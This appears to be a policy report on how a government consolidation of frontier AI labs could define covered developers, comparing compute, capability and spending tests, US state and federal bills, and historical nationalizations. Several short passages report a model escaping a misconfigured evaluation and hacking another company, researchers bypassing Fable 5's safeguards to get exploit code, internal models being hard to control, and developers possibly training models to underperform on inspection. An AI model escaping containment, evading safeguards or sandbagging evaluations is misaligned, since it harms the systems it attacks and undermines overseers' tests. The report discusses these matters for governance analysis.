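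Developers' own frameworks also set capability thresholds. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out critical cyber abilities. On September 1 it announced that Astra had reached its "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get the strongest abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A consolidation would need a higher standard of proof than developers use, because being unable to rule out an ability is enough reason to delay a product but a weak reason to take over a company.

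The government would also have to decide who runs the tests. A developer knows best how to get good work out of its model, but it would have a strong reason to report a low score if a high one meant losing its independence. Outside evaluators need secure facilities and have to make few mistakes. Nolan reports that Irregular, a company testing Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, misconfigured an evaluation, which let the model get onto the internet and break into another company's systems. Within the US government, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested Anthropic's safeguards, while the June 2026 executive order puts the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of deciding which models count. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI instead.

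### The model has to exist first

Officials can apply a compute test to a training plan, but they generally can't measure a model's abilities until after training. A capability test therefore identifies a developer only after the developer has built the model that the consolidation was supposed to contain. By then, someone could steal the weights, and the engineers know how to reproduce them.

The delay matters less for established labs, because one dangerous model is enough for the test to cover everything a company trains afterwards. It matters most for newcomers, whose first dangerous model arrives without warning, and newcomers are the developers a capability test is supposed to catch when a compute test misses them. Officials also need a reason to test a newcomer at all. They can't evaluate every model, and if they use training compute to choose which ones to evaluate, they will again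 miss the small developer whose method needs little compute.

Public products lag behind what developers have. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported in November, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Ranking developers by their public models would therefore compare only lower bounds on their capability, and the gap between public and internal models may differ by company.

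Anthropic has confirmed one such case, "Model 2", which it describes as one of many exploratory versions that it trains without intending to release them. Yet its staff use Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, long agentic tasks and generating data. A rule that requires testing before release would not cover Model 2. Under a consolidation, the duty to test would have to begin when a developer's own staff start using a model, or earlier, at fixed points during training.

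### Mythos and Fable 5

Three episodes in 2026 put parts of this idea into practice. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that in April Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities and gave it to a little over 40 organizations. Anthropic itself chose which ability to test, ran the tests and set the limit. It expected other companies to release models with similar abilities in six to 18 months. OpenAI made its announcement about Astra less than five months later, though it used its own scale and the two models may not be equally dangerous. A fixed capability threshold set in April to cover only Anthropic would probably have covered at least two companies by the autumn.

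On June 9 Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few partners for defensive work. An evaluator who tested the two products as customers received them could reach opposite conclusions about the same weights. A consolidation would have to test the weights, because whoever holds them can remove the safeguards. Executive Order 14110 likewise covered models with dangerous abilities even if users received them with safeguards.

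Three days after both products were released, the government barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter imposing the ban. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

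The cause turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities when given the same work, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders can repeat the comparison, since many of the models are publicly available.

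If Anthropic is right, a consistent capability test based on this behavior would have covered several companies or none. A baseline was missing, meaning a measure of what the model adds to what people can already do with other tools. The draft scale for rating such bypasses that Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others includes this measure as "capability gain". A consolidation could also use a baseline, but once someone published an open-weight model with a given ability, closed models with the same ability would no longer add anything, and the test would no longer cover their developers. That is reasonable if the aim was to contain the ability, which is already public, but not if the aim was to end a race.

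The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic had changed the safeguards around the model without showing that the model itself was weaker. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) recounts that OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, had meanwhile limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to entities the government had vetted. In both cases officials dealt with one company at a time and controlled who could use a model, without having to say which developers belong in a general category.

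### What the June 2026 order covers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, a week before the Fable 5 release. The text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers only models and does not define a covered developer, though some accounts refer to "covered frontier labs". It tells agencies to create a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", but it contains no compute figure. The director of the NSA decides which models meet the threshold, after consulting other officials.

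Under a voluntary arrangement, developers can ask the government whether a model still under development would qualify as a covered model. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

Officials then wrote a framework to put the order into effect, but they were still keeping it private in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covered. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports, citing people briefed on the framework, that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

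This definition would be a poor boundary for consolidation. A model has to meet all three conditions, so a lab could apparently leave the category by publishing its weights. The benchmark in the order measures only hacking, so a company whose models were the best in the world at AI research but mediocre at cyberattacks would stay outside, even though it might be the strongest competitor to the government's project. Asking for nearly finished models also makes the timing problem worse. The framework does make a rare attempt to deal with internal use, by limiting employees' access to a model during the review.

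Secret tests create a separate problem, because a company can't obey a ban if it doesn't know where the ban begins. But there are good reasons to classify a test of hacking ability, since the tasks could help attackers and a developer could train its model on them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the dangerous tests classified and adding a public screen, based on computing or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. A consolidation would need at least such a screen, as well as a way for a company to contest the result of a test it isn't allowed to see.

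The order may also have more force in practice than in law. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". An article in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have made the framework mandatory without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. If so, officials would have to go to Congress to turn the order's list of covered models into a list of companies to absorb.

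### Designation under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a more developed legal definition, which combines measurement with judgment. It classifies a model as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if evaluations show "high impact capabilities", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

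The Commission has to consider seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act when it designates a model. They include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, results on benchmarks and other evaluations, and the number of users. The Commission can also change the compute threshold and add new benchmarks as technology improves.

This arrangement answers some of the objections to a compute test. Most developers can tell reasonably well from the number where they stand, and designation deals with unusual cases such as OpenAI's o1-mini. But the criteria are better suited to a law that manages risks to the public than to one that takes over companies. A model with many users can do more harm if it goes wrong, so a regulator should consider how many users it has. For a consolidation, popularity is a poor guide to whether a developer can do frontier work, and a private lab with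 no customers may matter most.

Designation also puts a lot of trust in whoever decides. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, where the penalty was the loss of government business, a federal judge found unlawful retaliation. A power to designate companies for absorption would be far more tempting to misuse. Each designation would need written reasons, a deadline for review and an appeal that the company could finish before its staff and customers left.

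### Keeping the definition up to date

Tests of ability go out of date quickly, and American agencies would be slow to update them. To amend a regulation, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, answer them, publish the final version and wait another 30 to 60 days for it to take effect. *Legal Considerations* says the process takes from several months to several years. White House review of economically important rules typically adds several months. If Anthropic was right that rivals would match Mythos Preview in six to 18 months, a definition written around that model could be out of date before it took effect.

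Agencies can skip some of these steps for "good cause". The Commerce Department did so in October 2023, when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on sales of advanced chips to China. Congress can also shorten the process by statute.

In the 1990s, the government defined supercomputers for export controls by how many million theoretical operations they could perform each second. Ordinary computers kept reaching the threshold, so officials raised it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself stopped making sense, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. An AI benchmark can fail in the same way once every serious model gets a nearly perfect score.

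Courts also no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024, in *Loper Bright*. Under the earlier rule, a federal court in 2011 let the Department of Energy treat motors of up to 3 horsepower as "small electric motors", although manufacturers argued that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. A judge would now decide which reading of the statute is better, and could end up deciding what "state-of-the-art" means.

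Congress can avoid much of this by expressly telling an agency to define the term, but it then has to decide how much freedom to give the agency. If the statute lets the agency update only a compute figure, the agency may be unable to switch to a capability test when compute stops being useful. Opponents of a statute that allows any definition can argue that Congress has handed over its power to make law. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in 2022, an agency also needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance, and taking over the country's leading AI companies would surely be one. A capability test for consolidation therefore probably needs a statute that names the abilities and the standard of proof, and lets the agency update the tasks and scores.

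### A compute line with a capability condition

Some of these problems shrink if officials use compute to choose which developers to examine and capability to decide what happens next. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* contains a draft treaty of this kind. A coalition led by the United States, which would hold 52 percent of the votes, would build artificial general intelligence, and its members would restrict frontier training outside the project. A member could train a model above 10^27 FLOP only with the project's approval and under oversight to verify that it was not giving the model the ability to meaningfully automate AI research and development. The project could change the compute threshold over time. Forethought presents the proposal as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

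The first condition is practical because few organizations can afford a run of that size. Overseers would arrive before training started, which largely solves the timing problem for runs above the threshold. The treaty has no capability condition for runs below it, so a developer could train a model with 9 × 10^26 FLOP without any limit on how good it was at AI research.

The second condition is much harder to check, first because the draft treaty doesn't set a figure for "meaningfully". If a model takes over a share f of the research work and does it almost instantly, while people still have to do the rest, research goes 1 / (1 − f) times as fast. That is 1.25 times as fast if the model does 20 percent of the work, 2 times at 50 percent, and 10 times at 90 percent. A benchmark score doesn't measure f, which depends on how well the model's work fits with everyone else's.

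The ability to do AI research is also hard to leave out of a model. That research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results, and customers pay for models that do these things. To satisfy an inspector, a company training a general-purpose assistant would have to make it bad at its most valuable work. A company training a huge network to predict the weather could probably pass inspection, since the network can't write programs at all.

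Passing such a test shows that a model can carry out a research project, but failing is weaker evidence that it can't. The model may have lacked the right tools or enough attempts, or its developer may have trained it to do poorly. Further training after the inspection could also enable it to pass. Even Anthropic, with full access to its own systems, was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer registered improvements.

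Overseers could do better by testing partly trained versions throughout the run and stopping it if one passed. They could also inspect the developer's records to see how much research its staff had delegated to the model, though by then the model would already have the ability. It is sensible to assume that a general-purpose model of this size can help substantially with AI research unless the developer shows otherwise. On that assumption, the treaty's second condition would forbid most of the training runs that the first allows the project to approve.

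## Can the size and type of organization mark the boundary?

Compute and capability tests cover a developer based on the models it makes, while an organization test uses facts about the developer itself, such as its revenue, research spending, line of business or presence on a list. This suits a consolidation in one respect, because a government would absorb an organization, with its staff, contracts and buildings.

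*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest case for tests of this kind. The paper is about regulation and does not propose nationalization. The strictest oversight it mentions is the kind that nuclear power plants face, which it does not endorse.

### Why cover companies instead of models?

Ball and Ramakrishnan share the usual complaints about compute thresholds, including disputes over what counts as training. They also object to laws that apply once a company finds a dangerous ability, because such laws give the company a reason not to look, and the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about these risks.

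Their main argument is that many risks don't come from any single model. A developer might guard an algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign adversary steals it and builds powerful models. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might own a very capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model with some, and the danger would come from using them together. Regulators who examined each model separately could miss these risks.

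Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI development is much more like banking than like making drugs. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so American law regulates many banks as institutions, partly according to size. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory, so the law regulates drugs one product at a time.

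Their sample statute defines two terms. "Covered artificial intelligence research and development" means work to develop or train advanced models on extensive, diverse data, with the "express or foreseeable aim" that a model can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks and can adapt or reason at least as well as a typical person. A "covered frontier developer" is an individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on such work in the prior calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They call the wording illustrative. Legislators could change the dollar amount, count only spending on computing, or combine the spending test with a compute threshold.

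They estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems. This is not a count of firms that spend more than $1 billion, but it fits Epoch AI's list, which had seven American developers above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025.

A company could divide its research budget among several legal entities so that none of them passes $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have ways to deal with this. Courts and regulators can hold owners responsible for a sham company's debts, pool the assets of related companies in bankruptcy, treat linked firms as one employer, and apply common-control tests to banks. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that so few companies work at the frontier that a bad-faith split would be easy to spot.

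They worry more about the objection that, if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a rule for large developers will miss many of the people who have them. They reply that the largest developers would still need their own rules, but admit that they have no very good answer for everyone else.

### What carries over to absorption

Some of these reasons become stronger when the government intends to take a company over. A consolidation has to contain know-how that is in people's heads, code and records of failed experiments, and an organization test covers all of it. Such a test also avoids the timing problem of capability tests, because a company's spending can bring it inside the boundary before it finishes its first dangerous model.

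The argument for a high threshold doesn't apply well to a consolidation. Ball and Ramakrishnan want to spare startups the cost of compliance, and they can do so because their regime is mainly meant to gather evidence. If a consolidation is meant to end a race, startups are a concern, especially any founded by engineers who have just left the government's project. At Grok 4's rate, 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million, so such a startup could pay for several runs of that size each year and stay under the $1 billion threshold.

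Heavy spending also doesn't prove that a company is good at training models. A regulator can find out by asking a big spender for reports, but a government needs better evidence than a budget before it absorbs a company. The clause about planned spending is especially risky. A company that drops its plan after filing a report has lost very little, but it may not get its independence back if the government has already taken it over.

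A regulator can place duties on a whole conglomerate at modest cost, but a consolidation that used the same definition to decide what to take would also acquire all the conglomerate's businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

### The test in three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted an organization test that applies only after a compute test. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer, whatever its size, as a person who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer has extra duties as a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

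The revenue threshold was originally $100 million. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the sponsors raised it to answer opponents' concerns and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. The Department of Technology can now only recommend changes, and its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027.

Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) describes an earlier version of New York's law, which covered anyone who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. The governor then negotiated an amendment, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates to March 27, 2026. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses California's thresholds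 of more than 10^26 operations and, for large developers, more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. A lab that spends heavily but sells nothing therefore no longer counts as large in New York. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the same thresholds of 10^26 operations for training and $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue.

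All three laws define an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or through intermediaries. The revenue test includes all of affiliates' revenue, even from businesses unrelated to AI, so a small lab owned by a supermarket chain would be a large frontier developer if it trained a model above the compute threshold.

The laws also sort organizations by type. New York exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state. New York's law and the engrossed Illinois bill (the version passed by one chamber) both end their definitions of "person" with "any other nongovernmental organization". Neither would therefore probably cover a project run directly by a federal department, even if it had absorbed labs that were previously covered.

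The wording differs on companies that adapt other firms' models. Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and trains it further with 10^24. In California and New York, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations, so this company is not one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) likewise concludes that New York's law doesn't cover firms that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed text, covers a person who "trains" a frontier model with computing power that meets the threshold, and the original training run counts toward that threshold. An official could therefore argue that the company had trained a frontier model of 2.01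 × 10^26 operations. The argument might well fail, but a company's survival in a consolidation shouldn't depend on it.

### Federal definitions in 2026

Federal drafters have been moving away from a pure revenue test. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft largely follows the state laws' definitions but adds a requirement that even an ordinary frontier developer have more than $50 million in gross revenue.

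Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, drops that floor for ordinary frontier developers and creates two higher tiers that combine revenue with AI spending. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published its own definition in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which combines training compute with spending and has no revenue test.

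| Rule | Training compute | Size of the organization |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois, large frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million gross revenue in the preceding calendar year |
| Great American AI Act draft, frontier developer | More than 10^26 | More than $50 million gross revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, large | More than 10^26 | Over 36 months, more than $50 million gross revenue and at least $1 billion on AI development |
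| FRONTIER Act, very large | More than 10^26 | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion gross revenue and at least $10 billion on AI development |
| ARI, covered developer | At least 10^26 | At least $100 million on training in the past year |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan, sample text | None | More than $1 billion on general AI research in a calendar year, spent or planned |

The FRONTIER Act's $1 billion is spread over 36 months, so it averages $333 million a year, a third of the $1 billion a year that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. ARI's spending condition adds little to its compute condition, because a single run at the compute threshold costs about $100 million at Grok 4's rate. The spending condition mostly removes developers that trained a large model more than a year ago and have since cut back.

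In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, describes its target as a "handful of companies". A Commerce Department official could raise the Act's compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. That limit is sensible for a reporting law whose sponsors fear that it will spread to small firms. A consolidation aimed at a fixed level of danger would need the power to lower the thresholds as algorithms improve.

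### Revenue, spending and lists applied to three developers

The variants are easiest to tell apart when each is applied alone, without a compute test first. OpenAI is a large seller. Safe Superintelligence, a lab founded in 2024, announced that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, and had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. In 2025, Perplexity, a search company, released a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 that it had trained further.

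| Developer | Revenue above $500 million a year | More than $1 billion a year on general AI research | List of leading labs written in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Safe Superintelligence | Not covered while it sells nothing | Uncertain, since its budget is private | Depends on who wrote the list |
| Perplexity | Covered if its sales are high enough | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

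OpenAI is inside every boundary. Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names it, along with Anthropic, among the firms that earn more than the Illinois law's $500 million threshold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, which is five times the $1 billion line even without researchers' pay.

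#### Revenue

Revenue is the easiest of these facts to check, because companies already report it for tax and to investors. But a lab can do frontier work for years on investors' money without selling anything. A revenue-based consolidation would leave out Safe Superintelligence for as long as it kept to its original plan of releasing no product before superintelligence, although a lab without the distraction of customers may be the most serious competitor to the government's project.

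The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap. A company must pass both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold to reach the large or very large tier, so a lab that had spent $10 billion on AI and sold nothing would have only the duties of an ordinary frontier developer.

Revenue tests also react slowly. A lab that started selling in February 2027 and took in $100 million a month would have earned $1.1 billion by the end of December. It would not become a large frontier developer under the state laws until January 2028, because those laws use revenue from the preceding calendar year. The FRONTIER Act largely fixes this by recalculating on the first day of each month.

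A revenue test alone also includes far too many companies. Thousands of businesses that train no models have sales above $500 million, and Perplexity could pass that line by selling subscriptions to a service built largely on other companies' work. The state laws avoid this problem only because they apply a compute test first. Senator Sanders's wealth fund bill, which has a $200 million receipts test, also needs a criterion other than size to identify an AI company.

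#### Spending

A spending test is better at finding a lab like Safe Superintelligence, but only if officials can see the lab's accounts. If the lab spent its $3 billion evenly over three years, it would spend exactly $1 billion a year and fall outside the boundary, because Ball and Ramakrishnan's text requires more than $1 billion. Spending slightly faster would put it inside.

The result also depends on what counts as AI research. Suppose a company spends the following in one year (the figures are invented):

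- $350 million on rented computing to train a general-purpose model
- $300 million on the salaries of the people who work on it
- $250 million on models that only rank advertisements
- $50 million on security and evaluation
- $600 million on chips for future general-purpose training, which it expects to last five years

Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition, the advertising models don't count, because nobody intends them to be general. Rented computing and salaries come to $650 million. If the company counts the chips when it pays for them, the total is $1.25 billion and the statute covers the company. If it spreads their cost over five years, the chips add $120 million a year, the total is $770 million, and the company is not covered. Security and evaluation can't change either result.

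The FRONTIER Act settles the question about chips. It counts amounts "paid or incurred" whether the company treats them as an immediate expense or as an asset. It also counts AI development of every kind, including narrow models, security and evaluation. The same company would therefore have $1.55 billion in qualifying spending, and would pass the 36-month spending line in its first year. This definition is harder to manipulate, but it is a worse measure of who can do frontier work, because about 16 percent of the total has nothing to do with a general-purpose model except that it uses similar mathematics. ($250 million of the $1.55 billion went on ranking advertisements.)

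Spending on deployed products causes another dispute. The FRONTIER Act's definition covers "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation" and leaves out the cost of answering customers' queries. A company such as Perplexity could presumably exclude what it pays to answer its users' questions with other developers' models. If it used the same rented models to write training data, that part of the bill would count. One invoice might cover both uses, and the company would decide how to divide it, at least until it was audited.

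For consolidation, the best boundary would probably combine Ball and Ramakrishnan's narrower purpose with the FRONTIER Act's treatment of chips. Officials would still have to judge what a company's researchers were trying to build, but they could consult budgets, job descriptions and records of computer use.

#### Lists

Of the variants, only a named list lets every company know on the day of the announcement whether it must join. It also needs no formula, so the government can include a small lab with an unusually good team and leave out a big spender with a poor one. But the lack of a formula also gives officials great freedom to reward friends and punish critics.

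Lists go out of date when companies change and when people move. In March 2024, for example, Microsoft licensed the models of Inflection, one of the seven American developers on Epoch AI's list, and hired most of its staff. A government that then absorbed Inflection, using a list from the year before, would have acquired the company's name and hardware but not the team that had trained its models.

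Illinois will publish a list of large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, and the FRONTIER Act would create a similar public registry as part of its reporting rules (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). These lists stay current because developers have to keep filing, but they omit any developer that doesn't file. In the engrossed Illinois text, the civil penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of any fees owed. That may be enough when filing is a formality, but a company would willingly pay it to avoid being absorbed.

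In a consolidation, a list of companies would probably work best if it came from applying a test. The statute could set a spending test, officials could apply it and publish the names, and each company could appeal before anything happened to it. Officials would then need to review the list regularly to catch new companies.

### Who controls an AI lab?

An aggregation rule counts companies under common control as one when applying a threshold. Without it, a developer could put its sales in one subsidiary and its research in another, and neither would meet a threshold based on both. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act all have such a rule.

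The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate has a drafting mistake. It covers an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", or is controlled in that way. Read literally, this includes a company and its subsidiary's subsidiary, but not a company and a subsidiary it owns directly. A court might interpret the definition to cover direct ownership anyway. The state laws avoid the problem by including both direct and indirect control.

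None of these texts defines "control" itself. This causes no problem when one company owns all of another, but AI labs often depend on outside companies for money, chips and customers, and those companies may have great influence over a lab without owning a majority of it.

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI shows how hard the question can be. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, the companies announced that Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of the new for-profit company and could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI also committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held about 26 percent but could appoint the whole board.

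Ball and Ramakrishnan point to banking law for a definition of control. Under the federal statute, a company controls a bank if it can vote at least 25 percent of any class of the bank's voting shares, if it controls the election of most of the directors, or if the Federal Reserve finds that it has a controlling influence over management or policies. Both Microsoft and the Foundation would have controlled OpenAI in October 2025 under the share test, provided that their shares carried ordinary votes. Only the Foundation would have controlled it under the board test. Microsoft might or might not have met the test of controlling influence, depending on how much weight an official gave to the cloud contract and the license.

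Events unrelated to influence can also change the result of the share test. If OpenAI issued 10 percent more shares to raise money and Microsoft bought none of them, Microsoft's stake would fall from 27 percent to about 24.5 percent. That would put it below the line, even though Microsoft would still have the same license and the same customer.

OpenAI's own sales put it over a revenue threshold, whether or not another company controls it. For a smaller lab, control could matter a great deal. Suppose a lab has trained a model above 10^26 operations, earns $40 million a year, and gets all its chips from a cloud company that owns 30 percent of it. If the cloud company controls the lab, the state laws count the cloud company's revenue and treat the lab as large. If it doesn't, the lab stays in the lower tier.

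New York requires some of the information that officials would need. A privately held large developer must name everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of it, or did in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it must name only owners of 50 percent or more. The engrossed Illinois text has the same thresholds. The ownership lists would reveal many investors, but they don't cover a cloud contract that lets a supplier cut off a lab's computing, or a license that gives a partner the lab's models.

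A consolidation would have to distinguish between two uses of "control". The first is to decide whether an affiliate's revenue counts when judging if a lab is large enough to cover, and a broad definition does limited harm there. The second is to decide whether to absorb the affiliate as well. That requires a much narrower definition, or the government could end up owning a cloud business because that business had invested in a lab. But a narrow definition could leave an affiliate with rights to the lab's technology. If the government absorbed OpenAI but not Microsoft, Microsoft would still have rights to OpenAI's models, and the government would have to buy back those rights, cancel them or accept a licensed copy of the technology outside its project.

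## How did earlier nationalizations choose which firms to take?

Between 1917 and 1982 the governments of the United States, Britain, India and France took over all or most of an industry and had to decide which firms to include. Only the American law on atomic energy closed a field to everyone else, as a national consolidation of AI would. In the other cases the government wanted most of an industry and could accept some firms staying private, so its rule for which firms to take could be looser.

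### Atomic energy: a material and an activity

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissionable material in the United States. This was mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, which can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Nobody else could produce these materials on their own account, and with one exception nobody else could own a plant for producing them. The law named no companies and set no size threshold, so it applied to firms of any size, including those founded later. The government had paid for the wartime bomb plants and already owned them, so there was hardly any private industry to absorb.

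The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made an exception for private facilities that were useful for research and, in the Atomic Energy Commission's opinion, could not produce enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Under the act, North Carolina State College could start a small research reactor in 1953, with uranium that the commission owned. Traders in uranium and thorium needed a license, except for quantities that the commission considered unimportant. Both exemptions relied on official judgment, but there was less room for argument because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, called the critical mass. States may now regulate some nuclear material themselves if the quantity is too small to form a critical mass, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Atomic Energy Act (including the Price-Anderson Act)*.

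The commission hired universities and companies to do most of the work. The University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, General Electric made plutonium at Hanford, and Union Carbide ran plants at Oak Ridge. The government owned the material and the plants but did not have to absorb the organizations that ran them.

Congress also tried to control knowledge by restricting data about weapons and about the production of fissionable material, but such knowledge leaked. No private American company had built a bomb by August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one with help from designs that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed on from Los Alamos.

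In February 1954 President Eisenhower asked Congress to let private industry back into atomic energy. He argued that affordable atomic power had seemed very remote in 1946 but was now in sight, and that private enterprise would help to develop it. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let companies own and run reactors with a license. The government kept title to the nuclear fuel until Congress changed that rule in 1964, and it never gave up its monopoly on weapons. Although the ownership rules changed, National Academies Press' *The McMahon Act* finds that the 1946 definitions of the controlled materials remain almost word for word in current law.

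### Railroads: connection to the main system

President Wilson took control of the railroads in December 1917, after wartime traffic overwhelmed them and goods piled up. He used a 1916 law that let the president take over transportation in wartime, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads*. The owners kept their shares, and the government paid them for using the lines.

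The railroad network had well over 2,000 companies, but only about 185 ran major systems, each with operating revenue of at least $1 million a year. Most of the others were short lines, switching companies, or lines that served a single factory. Nobody doubted that the nationalization should include the major systems. It was harder to decide whether to include the short lines, because they relied on larger railroads to carry their traffic onward.

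In March 1918, Congress set a test for independent railroads in *An Act To provide for the operation of transportation systems* (1918). An independent railroad counted as under federal control if it had competed with a railroad that the president had taken, or if it connected with one and carried general traffic for the public. The act excluded electric street railways. The test was very wide, since a railroad that connects with no other is of little use. Congress therefore let the president release, until July 1, 1918, any line whose control he judged "not needful or desirable". The government owed a line no compensation after its release.

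Officials released many short lines just before the deadline, and many of the owners objected because they had lost a guaranteed income and feared that the government would send traffic over its own routes. The government also set freight rates and had raised wages on the main lines, so a released railroad faced higher costs but could not freely raise its prices. Officials offered these companies contracts meant to protect their supply of freight cars and their share of through traffic, but not all of them were satisfied. In the *Transportation Act of 1920*, Congress agreed to cover operating deficits of railroads that had stayed outside federal control but connected or competed with the lines inside it.

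The whole arrangement was temporary. The railroads returned to private control on March 1, 1920, as Groff (2021) notes in *The Railway Control Act*.

### Steel and banks: thresholds that became lists

Britain nationalized its steel industry twice. The 1948 plan was to take 107 companies, and the government took 92 in February 1951, according to *Iron and Steel Corporation of Great Britain* in Grace's Guide. A Conservative government then sold most of them back. When Labour nationalized steel again in 1967, it took only the fourteen largest producers, which together made about 90 percent of British steel.

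Accounts differ on the size threshold for nationalizing British steel companies. *British Steel plc*, a company history, gives it as output of more than 475,000 tons, while Jackson, Leopold and Tuck (1993), in *Decentralization of Collective Bargaining*, give it as the capacity to produce 400,000 tonnes. A company with idle furnaces could meet the capacity threshold without meeting the output threshold. No company had to argue the point in court, because the statute named all fourteen. The Science Museum Group's *British Steel Corporation* lists them. A statutory list can also name only part of a conglomerate. The government took the GKN Steel Company but left its parent, an engineering group that also made car parts, in private hands.

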